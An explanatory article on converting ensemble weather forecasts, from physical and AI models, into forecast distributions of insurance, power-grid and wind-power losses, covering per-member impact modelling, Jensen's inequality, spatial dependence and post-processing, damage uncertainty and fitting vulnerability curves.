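# Turning ensemble weather forecasts into distributions of predicted losses, and judging their calibration

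## From a weather ensemble to a forecast of losses

An ensemble weather forecast is a set of forecasts for the same period, each of them a possible course of the weather. Each forecast in the set is a member of the ensemble. Forecasting centres run many members because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors at the start can grow within days into quite different weather. The practice is now routine worldwide: ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes a shared archive that holds ensembles from 13 global centres. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that runs its own global models.)

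Running every member of an ensemble through an impact model turns the ensemble into a forecast of losses. An impact model is a fitted relation that estimates damage or loss from the weather at a place and what stands there. Fifty-one members give fifty-one losses, and sorting and counting them produces a loss distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of the loss.

ECMWF and its American counterpart, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, have run ensemble forecasts operationally since 1992, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026). In 2003 James Taylor and Roberto Buizza published an early example of using an ensemble to forecast the effects of weather, converting 51 ensemble members into 51 scenarios of electricity demand up to ten days ahead. The average of those scenarios predicted demand better than a demand forecast based on a single conventional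 weather forecast, and their spread gave an estimate of the uncertainty.

### One storm through the chain

In an invented example, an insurer of 20,000 houses along a coast receives a 51-member ensemble forecast on Monday morning of a storm that may arrive on Thursday afternoon. The lead time, which is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for, is a little over three days. In some members the storm passes well to the north and the coast has a breezy day. In others it deepens offshore and gusts reach 40 metres per second.

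The insurer first has to extract from each ensemble member the weather that causes the damage. For roofs and trees this is usually the peak gust, the strongest wind over a few seconds, and for crops it may be heat. Rain causes flood damage when water gets inside the building, so Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, a review for actuaries, uses a model of terrain and drainage to turn rainfall into water depth at each property. Resolution matters a great deal here because a weather model has one value for a grid cell many kilometres wide, and an average water depth over such a cell hides the difference between a house on a hill and a house beside the river.

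The next input is the exposure, a list of the houses in the storm's path with each one's location, construction, rebuilding cost and insurance cover. The impact model then estimates the damage to each house from the gust speed. Suppose that, for one type of house, it puts the damage at 0.1% of the rebuilding cost in a gust of 30 metres per second and at 1% in a gust of 35. A house that costs 300,000 euros to rebuild then suffers 300 euros of damage in the weaker gust and 3,000 in the stronger. If the policyholder bears the first 500 euros, the insurer pays nothing in the first case and 2,500 euros in the second. Because losses rise so steeply with gust speed, the insurer runs the impact model on each ensemble member separately instead of on the ensemble's average weather.

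Flood damage also rises in steps. Blier-Wong points out that a little more water may hardly matter until it reaches an occupied floor, after which damage can rise sharply, and that policy limits cap the largest payments. Repair prices can also climb after a catastrophe because many owners need builders at once. An accurate weather forecast can therefore lead to a poor loss forecast.

The insurer now adds up the payments for all 20,000 houses within each member to get one total per member. This must come before any ranking or averaging across members. All the houses in a member meet the same storm, so the total already reflects the tendency of neighbouring houses to have losses together. Blier-Wong warns that any further dependence in the model should concern damage or repair costs given that storm, because otherwise the dependence from the shared storm is counted twice.

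Suppose 33 of the 51 ensemble members give a loss below one million euros, 12 give a loss between one and ten million, and 6 give a loss above ten million. The forecast probability of a loss above ten million is then 6 in 51, or about 12%. Counting members cannot produce a probability between zero and 1 in 51, or about 2%, which is a serious limit for anyone mainly worried about rare, ruinous storms. It also treats the impact model as exact. Houses hit by the same gust suffer different damage, so the 51 losses reflect uncertainty about the weather but not about the damage it causes.

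For the operator of a power network, the loss is usually a number of faults or of customers without supply, rather than an insurance payment. The exposure is the lines, the poles and the trees near them, and the impact model relates gusts to fault counts. For the owner of a wind farm, the loss is the shortfall in electricity compared with what the owner expected or has already sold. The impact model is the turbine's power curve, which gives output for each wind speed at rotor height. A typical turbine produces nothing below about 3 metres per second, reaches full power at around 12, and shuts down at about 25 to prevent damage. The wind farm therefore loses output both in calm weather and in severe storms, whereas an insurer's wind losses only increase with gust speed. The arithmetic across ensemble members is the same in all these cases, but an ensemble that is good for one may be mediocre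 for another.

### How the members are made

ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves equations for the motion and heat of the air on a grid with points about 9 kilometres apart. Its main ensemble runs 15 days ahead and has one control member, which starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, and 50 members that ECMWF deliberately perturbs.

Part of the disturbance goes into the starting conditions. ECMWF makes its analysis, the best reconstruction of the current weather from observations and a model, 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations in line with their estimated errors. Because these analyses do not yet sample the true starting error reliably, ECMWF also adds disturbances built from singular vectors, the patterns that grow fastest over the first 48 hours. A forecast can go wrong in far more directions than 50 members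 can explore, and a purely random set might miss the few unstable directions that matter. The members could then agree and all be wrong, so that an insurer sees 51 small predicted losses on Monday and suffers a very large one on Thursday.

The remaining disturbances are to the model's physics. The IFS approximates processes smaller than its grid cells, such as turbulence near the ground or a single thundercloud, and nobody knows the right settings for these approximations. Since November 2024 ECMWF has varied 27 uncertain elements of them at random, differently in each member, in patterns that extend over 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres and last from a few days to a month.

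An AI weather model does without most of this machinery. Developers train a neural network on decades of past analyses to predict the weather some hours ahead, then feed each output back in as the next input to extend the forecast. To get an ensemble, they need a source of randomness. GenCast, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, is a diffusion model that refines random noise, in many small steps, into a weather state that could plausibly follow the previous ones. Google's later models, functional generative networks (FGN), use randomness more directly. A short list of random numbers shifts the network's internal layers, and a different list gives a different ensemble member. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, works in a related way, combining injected noise with disturbed starting conditions.

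Google and ECMWF both train these noise-driven networks with versions of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the squared gap between the cumulative distributions of the forecast and the outcome, integrated over all values. Roughly, an ensemble scores well if its members are close to what happened and differ from one another by about as much as they miss. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, explain that a network fits its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data, so the ensemble would be too narrow for new weather. They therefore switch off random parts of the network. All members lose the same parts within a training step, but each loses different parts in a real forecast, which widens the ensemble.

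An insurer's total loss across a portfolio depends on how many places a storm hits together. The training score for WeatherNext 3 doesn't directly measure this, because it is calculated separately for each variable at each place and time. The forecasts may well get it right anyway, since each ensemble member is a whole weather map, but a user should check.

The main systems stood as follows in early December 2026.

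| Ensemble | Members | What makes the members differ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble (ECMWF) | 50 and a control | Disturbed starts, randomly varied physics | Operational |
| AIFS ENS v2 (ECMWF) | 51 | Disturbed starts, injected noise | Operational; version 2 since May 2026 |
| AIGEFS (NOAA) | 31 | Disturbed starts, several versions of the network | Operational since December 2025 |
| HGEFS (NOAA) | 62 | AIGEFS pooled with 31 physical members | Operational since December 2025 |
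| WeatherNext 3 (Google) | 64 | Injected noise, two trained networks, parts switched off | Runs every hour; Google calls it experimental |
| GenCast (Google) | 50 | Diffusion from random noise | Superseded; available for research |

*NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC, 2025) reports early results from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), in which the agency's AI ensemble had 18 to 24 more hours of useful skill than its physical one. The pooled ensemble does better than either alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

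ECMWF's AI ensemble, *AIFS ENS v2*, forecasts rain, temperature, and wind at 10 and 100 metres above the ground, but not gusts. Google's list of variables for its AI ensemble, WeatherNext 3, does not include gusts either. A wind farm owner can still apply a power curve to the forecast wind, but an insurer forecasting damage has to estimate gusts from the mean wind, which adds error, or use a physical ensemble. AIFS ENS also forecasts in six-hour steps, so the worst of a fast storm can pass between two of them.

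The evidence on wind is also mixed. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, guidance for the first version, the AI ensemble beats the physical one on most medium-range scores, but windstorms can look weaker in it. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The raw physical forecasts were substantially better at every lead time, though the gap shrank a lot after post-processing, a statistical correction based on past forecasts and observations. The comparison used the nearest grid point in each model, and the AI ensemble's grid of about 30 kilometres misses more of the local wind than the physical ensemble's 9-kilometre grid, so resolution is probably part of the explanation. Both systems have since been upgraded, but a high overall score is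 still a weak reason to pick an ensemble for forecasting storm losses.

### This week's losses and this year's

Many insurers already have another loss distribution, from a catastrophe model. Such a model simulates many thousands of possible years of storms or floods and runs each event through an impact model much like the one above. This gives a distribution of losses for a whole year, from which the insurer can find, for example, the loss that has a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded. Insurers use this distribution to help set premiums and decide how much capital to hold.

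An insurer cannot use one of the two distributions in place of the other. Blier-Wong explains that pricing and capital calculations need a model of how often events occur over the period and how they occur together, while a forecast ensemble can be used to estimate losses given the current weather information. On a calm Monday in June, the ensemble can correctly give practically no chance of a ten-million-euro loss by Friday while the catastrophe model correctly gives a 10% chance of one within the year.

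Loss forecasts are also easier to check than catastrophe models, which can be compared with only one outcome a year. A forecaster can issue a loss distribution for the coming days every morning and compare hundreds of them a year with what followed, although most of those days will bring little or no loss.

The loss forecast approaches the background risk as the lead time grows. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which introduces an experimental AI ensemble that runs to six weeks, notes that most of the information in the starting state is gone after about two weeks. Beyond that point, a loss forecast can do little more than shift the usual odds for the season.

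### Terms for grading a forecast

Forecasters often use four terms when they compare these distributions with what happened. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if forecasts are calibrated, losses exceed ten million in about 12% of the cases where the forecast gave that a 12% chance. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better. A skill score is the fractional improvement of a forecast's score over that of a reference forecast, so 0.2 means 20% better than the reference and a negative value means worse.

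Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. An insurer who forecast the long-run frequency of storm losses every day would be well calibrated but would learn nothing about any particular day. Kocsis and Baran follow the usual principle of making the distribution as sharp as possible while keeping it calibrated. Skill scores depend on the reference forecast, so the same forecast can score well against the long-run frequency and poorly against a good competing forecast.

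## Why each member must be run separately

An insurer that averaged the members' winds and ran the impact model once on the result, to save work, would almost always underestimate storm damage, sometimes by a large factor.

Suppose ten members each forecast the peak gust on a stretch of coast. Gusts below 25 metres per second do no damage. Above that, the loss in millions of euros is 0.01 times the cube of the excess in metres per second. The last column gives the loss if every gust is 2 metres per second stronger.

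| Gust (m/s) | Loss (million euros) | Loss with 2 m/s added (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 27 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.27 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 3.43 |
| 31 | 2.16 | 5.12 |
| 33 | 5.12 | 10.00 |
| 36 | 13.31 | 21.97 |
| 43 | 58.32 | 80.00 |
| **Mean: 30** | **8.05** | **12.27** |

The mean gust, 30 metres per second, causes a loss of 1.25 million euros, but the mean of the ten members' losses is 8.05 million, more than six times as much. The strongest member accounts for 72% of the total loss, and eight of the ten members lose less than the mean. Adding 2 metres per second to every gust raises the mean loss by 52%, so a wind bias that might seem modest to a meteorologist is a serious error for the insurer.

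### Jensen's inequality

The general result behind this gap is Jensen's inequality, which dates from 1906. If a function φ is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, then

φ(E[x]) ≤ E[φ(x)],

where E stands for the mean. In words, the loss at the average weather is at most the average loss.

Because the loss curve is convex, the average of the members' losses cannot be lower than the loss at the mean gust. The curve never drops below the straight line that touches it at the mean gust, so every member's loss is at least as large as the line's value at that member's gust. In the example, this line rises by 0.75 million euros for each metre per second. At 43 metres per second the line gives 11 million and the curve 58 million, while at 22 the line gives minus 4.75 million and the curve zero. The members' deviations from the mean gust cancel, so the line's values average to exactly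 the loss at the mean gust, and the true losses average at least that much.

The gap between the mean loss and the loss at the mean gust depends on the spread of the gusts. If the loss curve is smooth, the gap is roughly half the curve's second derivative at the mean gust times the variance of the gusts, which accounts for 5.2 of the 6.8 million here. Most of the rest comes from the one member far above the others. If every member were half as far from the mean of 30 metres per second, the mean loss would fall from 8.05 to 2.74 million, so an ensemble with the right mean gust can still give a badly wrong mean loss.

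Averaging does no harm after the nonlinear step. *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning* (2025) applies the same inequality to thunderstorm probabilities computed from separate members. Because the Brier score is convex, the averaged probability never scores worse than the members do on average.

Chang, Emanuel and Amin (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Hurricane Wind-Induced Damage in Infrastructure Systems*, measured the gap for power lines in north-western Florida. Their forecasts had 1,000 members, each giving a possible track and intensity for one hurricane and the resulting wind at every location. Their impact model gives the expected number of failures per hour per kilometre of line, which is tiny and constant in winds below 20.6 metres per second and rises with the square of the wind speed above that.

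For Hurricane Hermine in 2016, a Category 1 storm, running the damage model once on the average winds gave 0.12 failures per kilometre. Running it on every member and averaging the results gave 3.34, about 28 times as many. Averaging the winds had smoothed the storm so much that the mean wind exceeded the threshold at only 6 of the 121 forecast times. For Hurricane Michael in 2018, a Category 5 storm, the average wind exceeded the threshold more often, and the ratio was only 1.67. Both ratios compare model results with each other, so they measure only the error from averaging the winds first with this damage curve, and the curve itself may be wrong.

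A forecast with the right average can still understate the chance of many failures. Chang and colleagues also calculated the probability of nine or more failures at four locations, allowing for randomness in which lines fail. The probability was 4.6 to 80 times as high when they used each member's failure rate separately as when they used the members' average rate. In the ten-member example, too, no member loses anything close to 8.05 million.

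Averaging the members' winds can also hide strong winds, because winds from opposite directions cancel out. If half the members have a westerly wind of 20 metres per second at a site and the other half an easterly of 20, the average wind is calm. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found this kind of error in GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that makes a single forecast. Its developers trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, which pushes a model towards the average of the possible futures, and its wind speeds were much too low. GenCast's members had almost no such bias. Someone who runs an impact model on a single forecast from a model like GraphCast therefore introduces the averaging error, even though they never averaged any members themselves.

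### When the gap reverses

For a concave function, one that bends downwards, the inequality is reversed. A wind turbine's power curve bends upwards where output rises with the cube of the wind speed, as *The impact of the spatial resolution of wind data* (2024) describes, and downwards where it levels off at full power.

If a turbine reaches full power at 12 metres per second and three members forecast winds of 9, 12 and 15, a single run on the mean wind of 12 gives full power. Run separately, the members give 42%, 100% and 100% of full power, an average of 81%, so the single run overestimates output. With winds of 5, 7 and 9, all on the rising part of the power curve, the mean wind gives 20% of full power and the members average 23%, so the single run underestimates output. The owner's loss is the shortfall in output, so using the mean wind underestimates the loss near full power and overestimates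 it in light winds.

Insurance contracts also make the loss curve convex in some places and concave in others. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears. The payment stays at zero until the loss exceeds the deductible, which makes the payment convex. A limit caps the payment, which makes it concave. Suppose a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, pays the part of the coast's loss that exceeds 10 million euros, up to a maximum payment of 20 million. The mean loss of 8.05 million is under 10 million, so applying the contract to the mean gives a payment of zero. Applying it to each member separately gives payments of 3.31 million in one member and 20 million in another, an average of 2.33 million across all members.

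A limit alone causes the opposite mistake. If the insurer pays at most 20 million, the limit does not reduce the mean loss of 8.05 million, but capping each of the ten losses before averaging gives 4.22 million.

The loss calculation should therefore apply the contract terms within each member, first each policy's deductible and limit, then the reinsurance recovery on the total. Blier-Wong also applies reinsurance after combining the policy losses.

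### Totals over many places

Suppose an insurer covers 100 districts, and each has a 10% chance of losing 1 million euros this week. The expected total loss is 10 million. If one large storm either hits all the districts or misses them all, the total is 100 million one time in ten and zero otherwise. If the districts' losses are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 3 million, and the chance of losing more than 20 million is below one in a thousand.

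A third possibility is a narrow storm that will certainly come ashore and hit ten neighbouring districts, though nobody knows which ten. The total loss is then 10 million in every member. An insurer who added up the districts' 95th-percentile losses would get 100 million, a total that occurs in no member.

The forecast for any single district is identical in all three cases, so checking districts one at a time cannot distinguish them. The cases differ only in which losses occur together, and adding up the losses within each member keeps that information.

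Actuaries know this problem from annual risk. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, shows that for a portfolio with four lines of business, accounting for the links between them leaves the expected loss unchanged but raises the 99th percentile, and with it the capital the insurer needs. *The role of spatial dependence for large-scale flood risk estimation* (Metin, Dung and colleagues, 2020) compared three assumptions about floods in Germany's Elbe catchment. Floods were either equally rare everywhere at once, independent from place to place, or linked as in a model of the region's rain and rivers. Expected annual damage was the same in all three cases, but for events rarer than about once in 200 years, assuming equal rarity everywhere gave twice the damage of the modelled links.

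Some insurance payouts depend directly on the combination of conditions across sites. Parametric insurance pays when a measured quantity such as sea level crosses a trigger, whatever the actual loss. *Measuring multivariate maximal tail dependence* (2026) examines a regional cover for three coastal sites, where a bad case for the policyholder is a once-in-a-century flood at two sites while the third stays below that level. Separate forecasts for the three sites, however good, cannot give the probability of this combination.

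### Correcting each place without losing the pattern

Forecasters often correct weather forecasts before anyone calculates losses, usually for one place, one variable and one lead time at a time. A common method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), adjusts the mean and variance of the members at a place using recent forecasts and observations, and returns a smooth distribution. This can improve the forecast at every place and still make the forecast of total loss worse, because the new distributions have no members to link a high value in Hamburg with a particular value in Bremen. If a forecaster draws 50 random values for each city, neighbouring towns have unrelated weather on the resulting 50 maps. Sorting the values and pairing highest with highest makes the opposite mistake, because every place then has its worst weather in the same member.

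Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, measured the effect of EMOS on ECMWF's 50-member wind forecasts for 129 German stations, two days ahead. EMOS improved the CRPS at single stations by about 13% but made the variogram score worse. The variogram score compares the observed difference in wind between each pair of stations with the average difference across the members, so it penalises a wrong spatial pattern that a station-by-station score cannot detect.

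The repair relies on a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. Any joint distribution F of several quantities splits into their separate distributions F₁, …, F_L and a function C, the copula, which describes how the quantities move together:

F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L)).

A forecaster can therefore correct the separate distributions and attach a copula afterwards. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, take the copula from the raw ensemble. Their method draws as many values from each corrected distribution as there are members, preferably at evenly spaced percentiles. It then assigns these values so that the members keep the ranking they had in the raw forecasts at that place. The following invented example has three members and two towns, with gusts in metres per second.

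| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, raw | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Town 2, raw | 28 | 35 | 26 |
| Town 1, corrected and reordered | 26 | 37 | 31 |
| Town 2, corrected and reordered | 32 | 39 | 27 |

The corrected values for Town 1 are 26, 31 and 37. Member B had the strongest raw gust there, so it receives the 37, and it also receives the strongest corrected value in Town 2. Each town keeps its corrected set of values, and the storm still strikes both towns in member B.

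Ensemble copula coupling takes almost no computing, but it assumes that the raw ensemble has the right pattern. The Schaake shuffle, which Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes the ranks from past observations instead. It uses as many historical dates as there are members and arranges the corrected values at each place in the same rank order as the weather observed there on those dates. The patterns are real, but in the standard version they don't depend on today's weather, so a storm may be given the pattern of quiet days. Newer versions choose dates that resemble the current forecast.

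In Lakatos's wind test, a version of the shuffle that picks past dates to fit the corrected forecasts beat the other established methods, including ensemble copula coupling. Treating the stations as independent was 27% worse than this version on the variogram score. Lakatos then improved on it by 5.5% to 8% with a search that starts from historical ranks, swaps two of them at a random station, and keeps the swap if it improves the scores on past forecasts. No method was best on every check of joint calibration. The scores are averages over nine months of mostly ordinary weather, while a storm insurer's losses depend on a few days.

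Restoring the links between weather variables doesn't always improve forecasts. Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, report that doing so with ensemble copula coupling made no noticeable difference to theirs, and they then sampled each variable independently. Their model predicts a single power figure from a handful of weather variables, and wind speed probably dominates the result. The links between variables matter most when many losses are added together or when a loss requires two conditions at once.

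### Tests of AI ensembles on regional totals

Price and colleagues tested GenCast's joint pattern by taking the average and maximum of each forecast variable over circular regions 120 to 3,828 kilometres across, then scoring those regional values. GenCast beat ECMWF's physical ensemble in about 98% of the comparisons.

They also ran a simplified test of wind power forecasts. They converted forecast winds at the sites of 5,344 wind farms to output with an idealised power curve, scaled it by each farm's capacity, and summed it within regions 120, 240 and 480 kilometres across. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than the physical ensemble's up to two days ahead, and 10% to 20% better from two to four days. They calculated the "observed" power by passing analysed winds 10 metres above the ground through the same curve, without using any recorded turbine output. The result therefore shows that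 GenCast forecasts regional wind well, but it leaves out every error in the power model.

Google's functional generative networks (FGN) are a harder case because their training score is calculated separately for each place. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, point out that such training doesn't guarantee a realistic joint pattern. A separate model for every location could score well and produce no spatial pattern at all. Yet FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages and by 7.5% on regional maxima. They speculate that, because only 32 random numbers drive all the variation in a forecast of 87 million values, the easiest way for the network to get every place right may be to learn how places vary together.

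FGN also beat GenCast by 6.5% at single locations, so part of that gain comes from better local forecasting, and the regional figures are weaker evidence about the spatial pattern than they look. Alet and colleagues also found faint honeycomb artefacts in some fields, and suspect that the network may impose false correlations between nearby points.

*Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (Howard and Barnes, 2026) is much less encouraging. Howard and Barnes trained a diffusion model, the same broad type of model as GenCast, to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. The model had skill at every gauge, but on the variogram score, a measure of joint skill, it did worse than random draws from past years. In a 40-variable toy atmosphere, more training data did not close the gap between local and joint skill, and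 an ensemble that solved the true equations had a much smaller gap. They conclude that the weakness is structural in learned models.

That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a small network and a toy system, given GenCast's results on regional totals. However, Price and colleagues tested regional values against a physical ensemble, whereas Howard and Barnes tested differences between places against historical weather.

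An insurer can use Howard and Barnes's method whichever view is right. They shuffle the members separately at each station, which leaves every local forecast unchanged but destroys the pattern between stations, then score the forecast again. An insurer can shuffle the members separately in each district and score the forecast of the portfolio total before and after. If shuffling makes no difference to the score over a good number of storms, the ensemble's pattern between districts is adding nothing to the forecast of the total.

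### Counting the storm once

Insurers who add up district losses within each member sometimes also have a correlation between districts, estimated from past claims. Most of that correlation probably comes from shared storms, which each member already includes. Applying it as well would count the storm twice, which Blier-Wong warns against, and the error can be large.

Suppose that, for a given storm, losses in the 100 districts scatter independently and equally around the impact model's estimates. Suppose also that past claims have a correlation of 0.6 between districts, but only because the districts share storms. If an analyst also applies the 0.6 correlation to the scatter, the standard deviation of the total loss around each member's estimate will be too large by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.6), or nearly eight.

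To avoid this, the analyst can run the impact model on the weather that occurred in past storms, subtract its estimates from the recorded losses, and correlate only the differences. Some correlation may well remain, for example because builders are scarce across the region after a storm, and that part belongs in the loss model.

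## Uncertainty in the damage relation itself

An impact model's estimates always differ from the recorded losses of past storms, even when the gusts are exactly right, because one house may have loose tiles while its neighbour stands behind a row of trees. A single damage curve gives only one loss per ensemble member, so the forecast leaves out damage uncertainty, the uncertainty about the loss that would remain if the weather were known.

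A damage curve can estimate the total damage in an area well but miss how it varies among buildings. Miralles, Davison and Schmid (2023), in *Bayesian Modeling of Insurance Claims for Hail Damage*, studied 46,254 claims for damaged buildings in the Swiss canton of Zurich and treated the hail as known from radar. A damage curve fitted to the claims gave good estimates of the damage in each 2-kilometre square. But when they divided each square's damage among all its buildings, the estimates were too low for 99.3% of the claims, because hail damages a few buildings badly and spares most of them.

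This matters when policies have deductibles. In the first section's example, a gust of 30 metres per second did 300 euros of damage to a house, less than the deductible of 500, so the insurer paid nothing. Suppose those 300 euros are an average over 100 houses, one with 30,000 euros of damage and 99 with none. Across 20,000 such houses, the insurer pays 200 claims of 29,500 euros, or 5.9 million euros, whereas the calculation from the damage curve gave zero.

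### Averaging distributions instead of losses

The remedy is an impact model that returns a distribution of losses for each member's weather. The forecaster then averages these distributions. If w₁, …, w_M are the members' weather and F(x | w) is the probability that the loss is at most x in weather w, the forecast probability of a loss of at most x is

F(x) = (1/M) × [F(x | w₁) + F(x | w₂) + … + F(x | w_M)].

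The ensemble members' loss distributions combine into what statisticians call a mixture, which is easiest to compute by sampling. The forecaster can draw 200 random losses from each of 51 members' distributions to get 10,200 equally likely losses, then apply the contract terms to each loss separately.

The variance of a mixture splits exactly into a weather part and a damage part. If member m's distribution has mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ is the average of the means, then

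variance of the loss = average of (μₘ − μ)² + average of σₘ².

The first term measures how much the expected loss differs between members, which reflects uncertainty in the weather. The second term is the average variance of the loss within a member, which reflects uncertainty in the damage relation. Using a single damage curve sets the second term to zero.

The ten-member storm from the previous section, with its mean loss of 8.05 million euros, shows the effect. Suppose that, for each member's gust, the curve gives the right average loss and the actual loss follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a standard deviation equal to its mean.

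| | Curve only | With damage uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (million euros) | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| Standard deviation (million euros) | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| Chance of a loss above 10 million | 20% | 15.5% |
| Chance of a loss above 100 million | 0% | 1.5% |

Uncertainty in the damage relation contributes 55% of the variance here, nearly all of it from the strongest member. The chance of losing more than 10 million falls because the member with an expected loss of 13.31 million always exceeded 10 million on the curve but now does so only 47% of the time, since most outcomes of a right-skewed distribution lie below its mean. The chance of losing more than 100 million, which matters most to someone worried about ruinous losses, was zero on the curve because the largest loss there was 58 million, and it is now above zero.

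Damage uncertainty also depends on the number of houses in the portfolio. Differences between individual houses largely average out. If a given gust damages 200 houses on average and the houses are independent, the number damaged has a standard deviation of about 14, or 7%. An error in the damage curve doesn't average out, because it affects every house at once. A curve that is 20% too low makes the total 20% too low, regardless of portfolio size. When sampling, the forecaster should therefore draw the curve's error once per simulated storm and the scatter separately for each house.

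### Fitting a vulnerability curve to insured losses

A vulnerability curve gives the average fraction of a property's value that a gust of a given speed destroys. In 2010, Schwierz and colleagues published a widely used open curve for European windstorms, using losses from British storms. It gives almost no damage below 15 metres per second and levels off above 60, at just under 4% of the property's value.

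Mishra, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Europe-wide windstorm damage modeling using insurance loss data*, refitted this curve to storms between 1999 and 2024 in 12 countries. They kept its shape and scaled its height by a single factor. For each storm, they combined maps of peak gusts and property values on a grid of about one kilometre, then compared the total modelled damage with the insured loss reported by PERILS, a company that collects loss figures from insurers. They used an optimiser to find the factor that made the modelled and reported losses agree best.

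Which damage relation is best depends on the measure of error, and Mishra and colleagues tried two. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the differences between estimated and actual losses in euros, so the largest storms dominate it. The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) squares the differences between the logarithms of the losses, so an estimate of half the true loss counts the same for a small storm as for a large one.

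The factor used to rescale a damage curve can depend strongly on which error measure it minimises, as an invented example with two storms shows. The original curve gives losses of 1 and 10 million euros, and the recorded losses are 3 and 10 million. Minimising RMSE gives a factor of 1.02, which fits the large storm almost exactly but leaves the predicted loss for the small one far too low. Minimising RMSLE gives a factor of 1.73, the geometric mean of the factors that would fit each storm exactly (3 and 1). The predicted total is then 19 million euros, 47% above the recorded 13 million, while the RMSE factor gives a total 14% too low.

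The real losses gave similar results. For Europe as a whole, minimising RMSE hardly changed the curve, while minimising RMSLE roughly doubled it, to a maximum of 7.6% of a property's value. For single countries, the RMSLE curves were highest in France, Belgium and Switzerland, with maxima above 15%, and lowest in Ireland, Great Britain and Norway, with maxima below 4%. With RMSE, the maxima for France, Belgium and Germany fell to between about 2% and 6%.

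Weaker storms in the record evidently cost more, relative to the original curve, than stronger storms did. Part of the reason may be that, for most of the period, the PERILS record included only storms with insured losses above 200 million euros. A storm with modest gusts exceeded that threshold only if it was unusually costly, so fitting the curve with a measure that gives all storms equal weight will push it up.

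Mishra and colleagues suggest RMSLE for estimating expected annual losses and RMSE for questions of capital and rare large losses. Their own results cast doubt on using RMSLE for annual losses. They calculated each country's average annual loss with both curves, while randomly varying the gusts, property values and curve height. The RMSLE curves gave 2.73 times the recorded average in Belgium, 3.01 times in the Netherlands and 2.94 times in Norway. The RMSE curves were much closer in Germany (0.98) and Switzerland (0.95), though they gave 0.60 in Belgium and 1.85 in Norway. In Ireland, RMSLE was closer, at 1.25 compared with 1.91 for RMSE. A few great storms largely determine the average annual loss, so a fit that gives them little weight can easily miss it.

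When Mishra and colleagues left out one storm at a time and refitted the curve, the predictions barely changed, so the result does not depend heavily on any single storm. But we cannot tell from this check which measure of error is right. Following earlier studies, they also allowed for an error of 20% either way in the height of the curve. That looks too small, since the choice of measure alone can double the height. Because every ensemble member uses the same curve, running more members will not reveal an error in the curve.

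A fitted damage curve also depends on the weather data used to fit it. Mishra and colleagues took their gusts from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, and cite studies in which ERA5 underestimates strong Atlantic winds by 8% to 10%. The fitted curve partly compensates by predicting more damage at a given gust speed. A forecaster who applies it to an ensemble without that bias will probably overestimate the loss.

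### Fitting a probability or a whole distribution

Logistic regression gives up on the size of the loss and predicts only the probability that it exceeds a chosen threshold. For a gust v, that probability is

p(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·v))),

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing a and b so that the recorded sequence of days with and without such a loss is as probable as possible.

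*An analysis of uncertainties and skill in forecasts of winter storm losses* (Pardowitz, Osinski and colleagues, 2016) fits one such curve for each of 439 German districts. The curves are fitted to daily insured losses to homes from October to March and the day's strongest gust in the German Weather Service's analyses, at the grid point nearest the district's centre. The slope of each curve expresses the damage uncertainty. The curve rises gradually from 0 to 1 because buildings differ and because a single grid point misses much of the local wind. If the gust alone determined whether the loss exceeded the threshold, the curve would jump from 0 to 1 at a critical gust. The forecast doesn't distinguish a loss just above the threshold from one a hundred times larger, unless the forecaster fits curves for several thresholds.

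Quantile regression predicts a level that the loss has a given probability of staying below. To fit the 90% quantile, the method penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The value that minimises the total penalty has 90% of outcomes below it. Fitting several quantiles as functions of the weather outlines the whole distribution of losses without assuming a particular shape.

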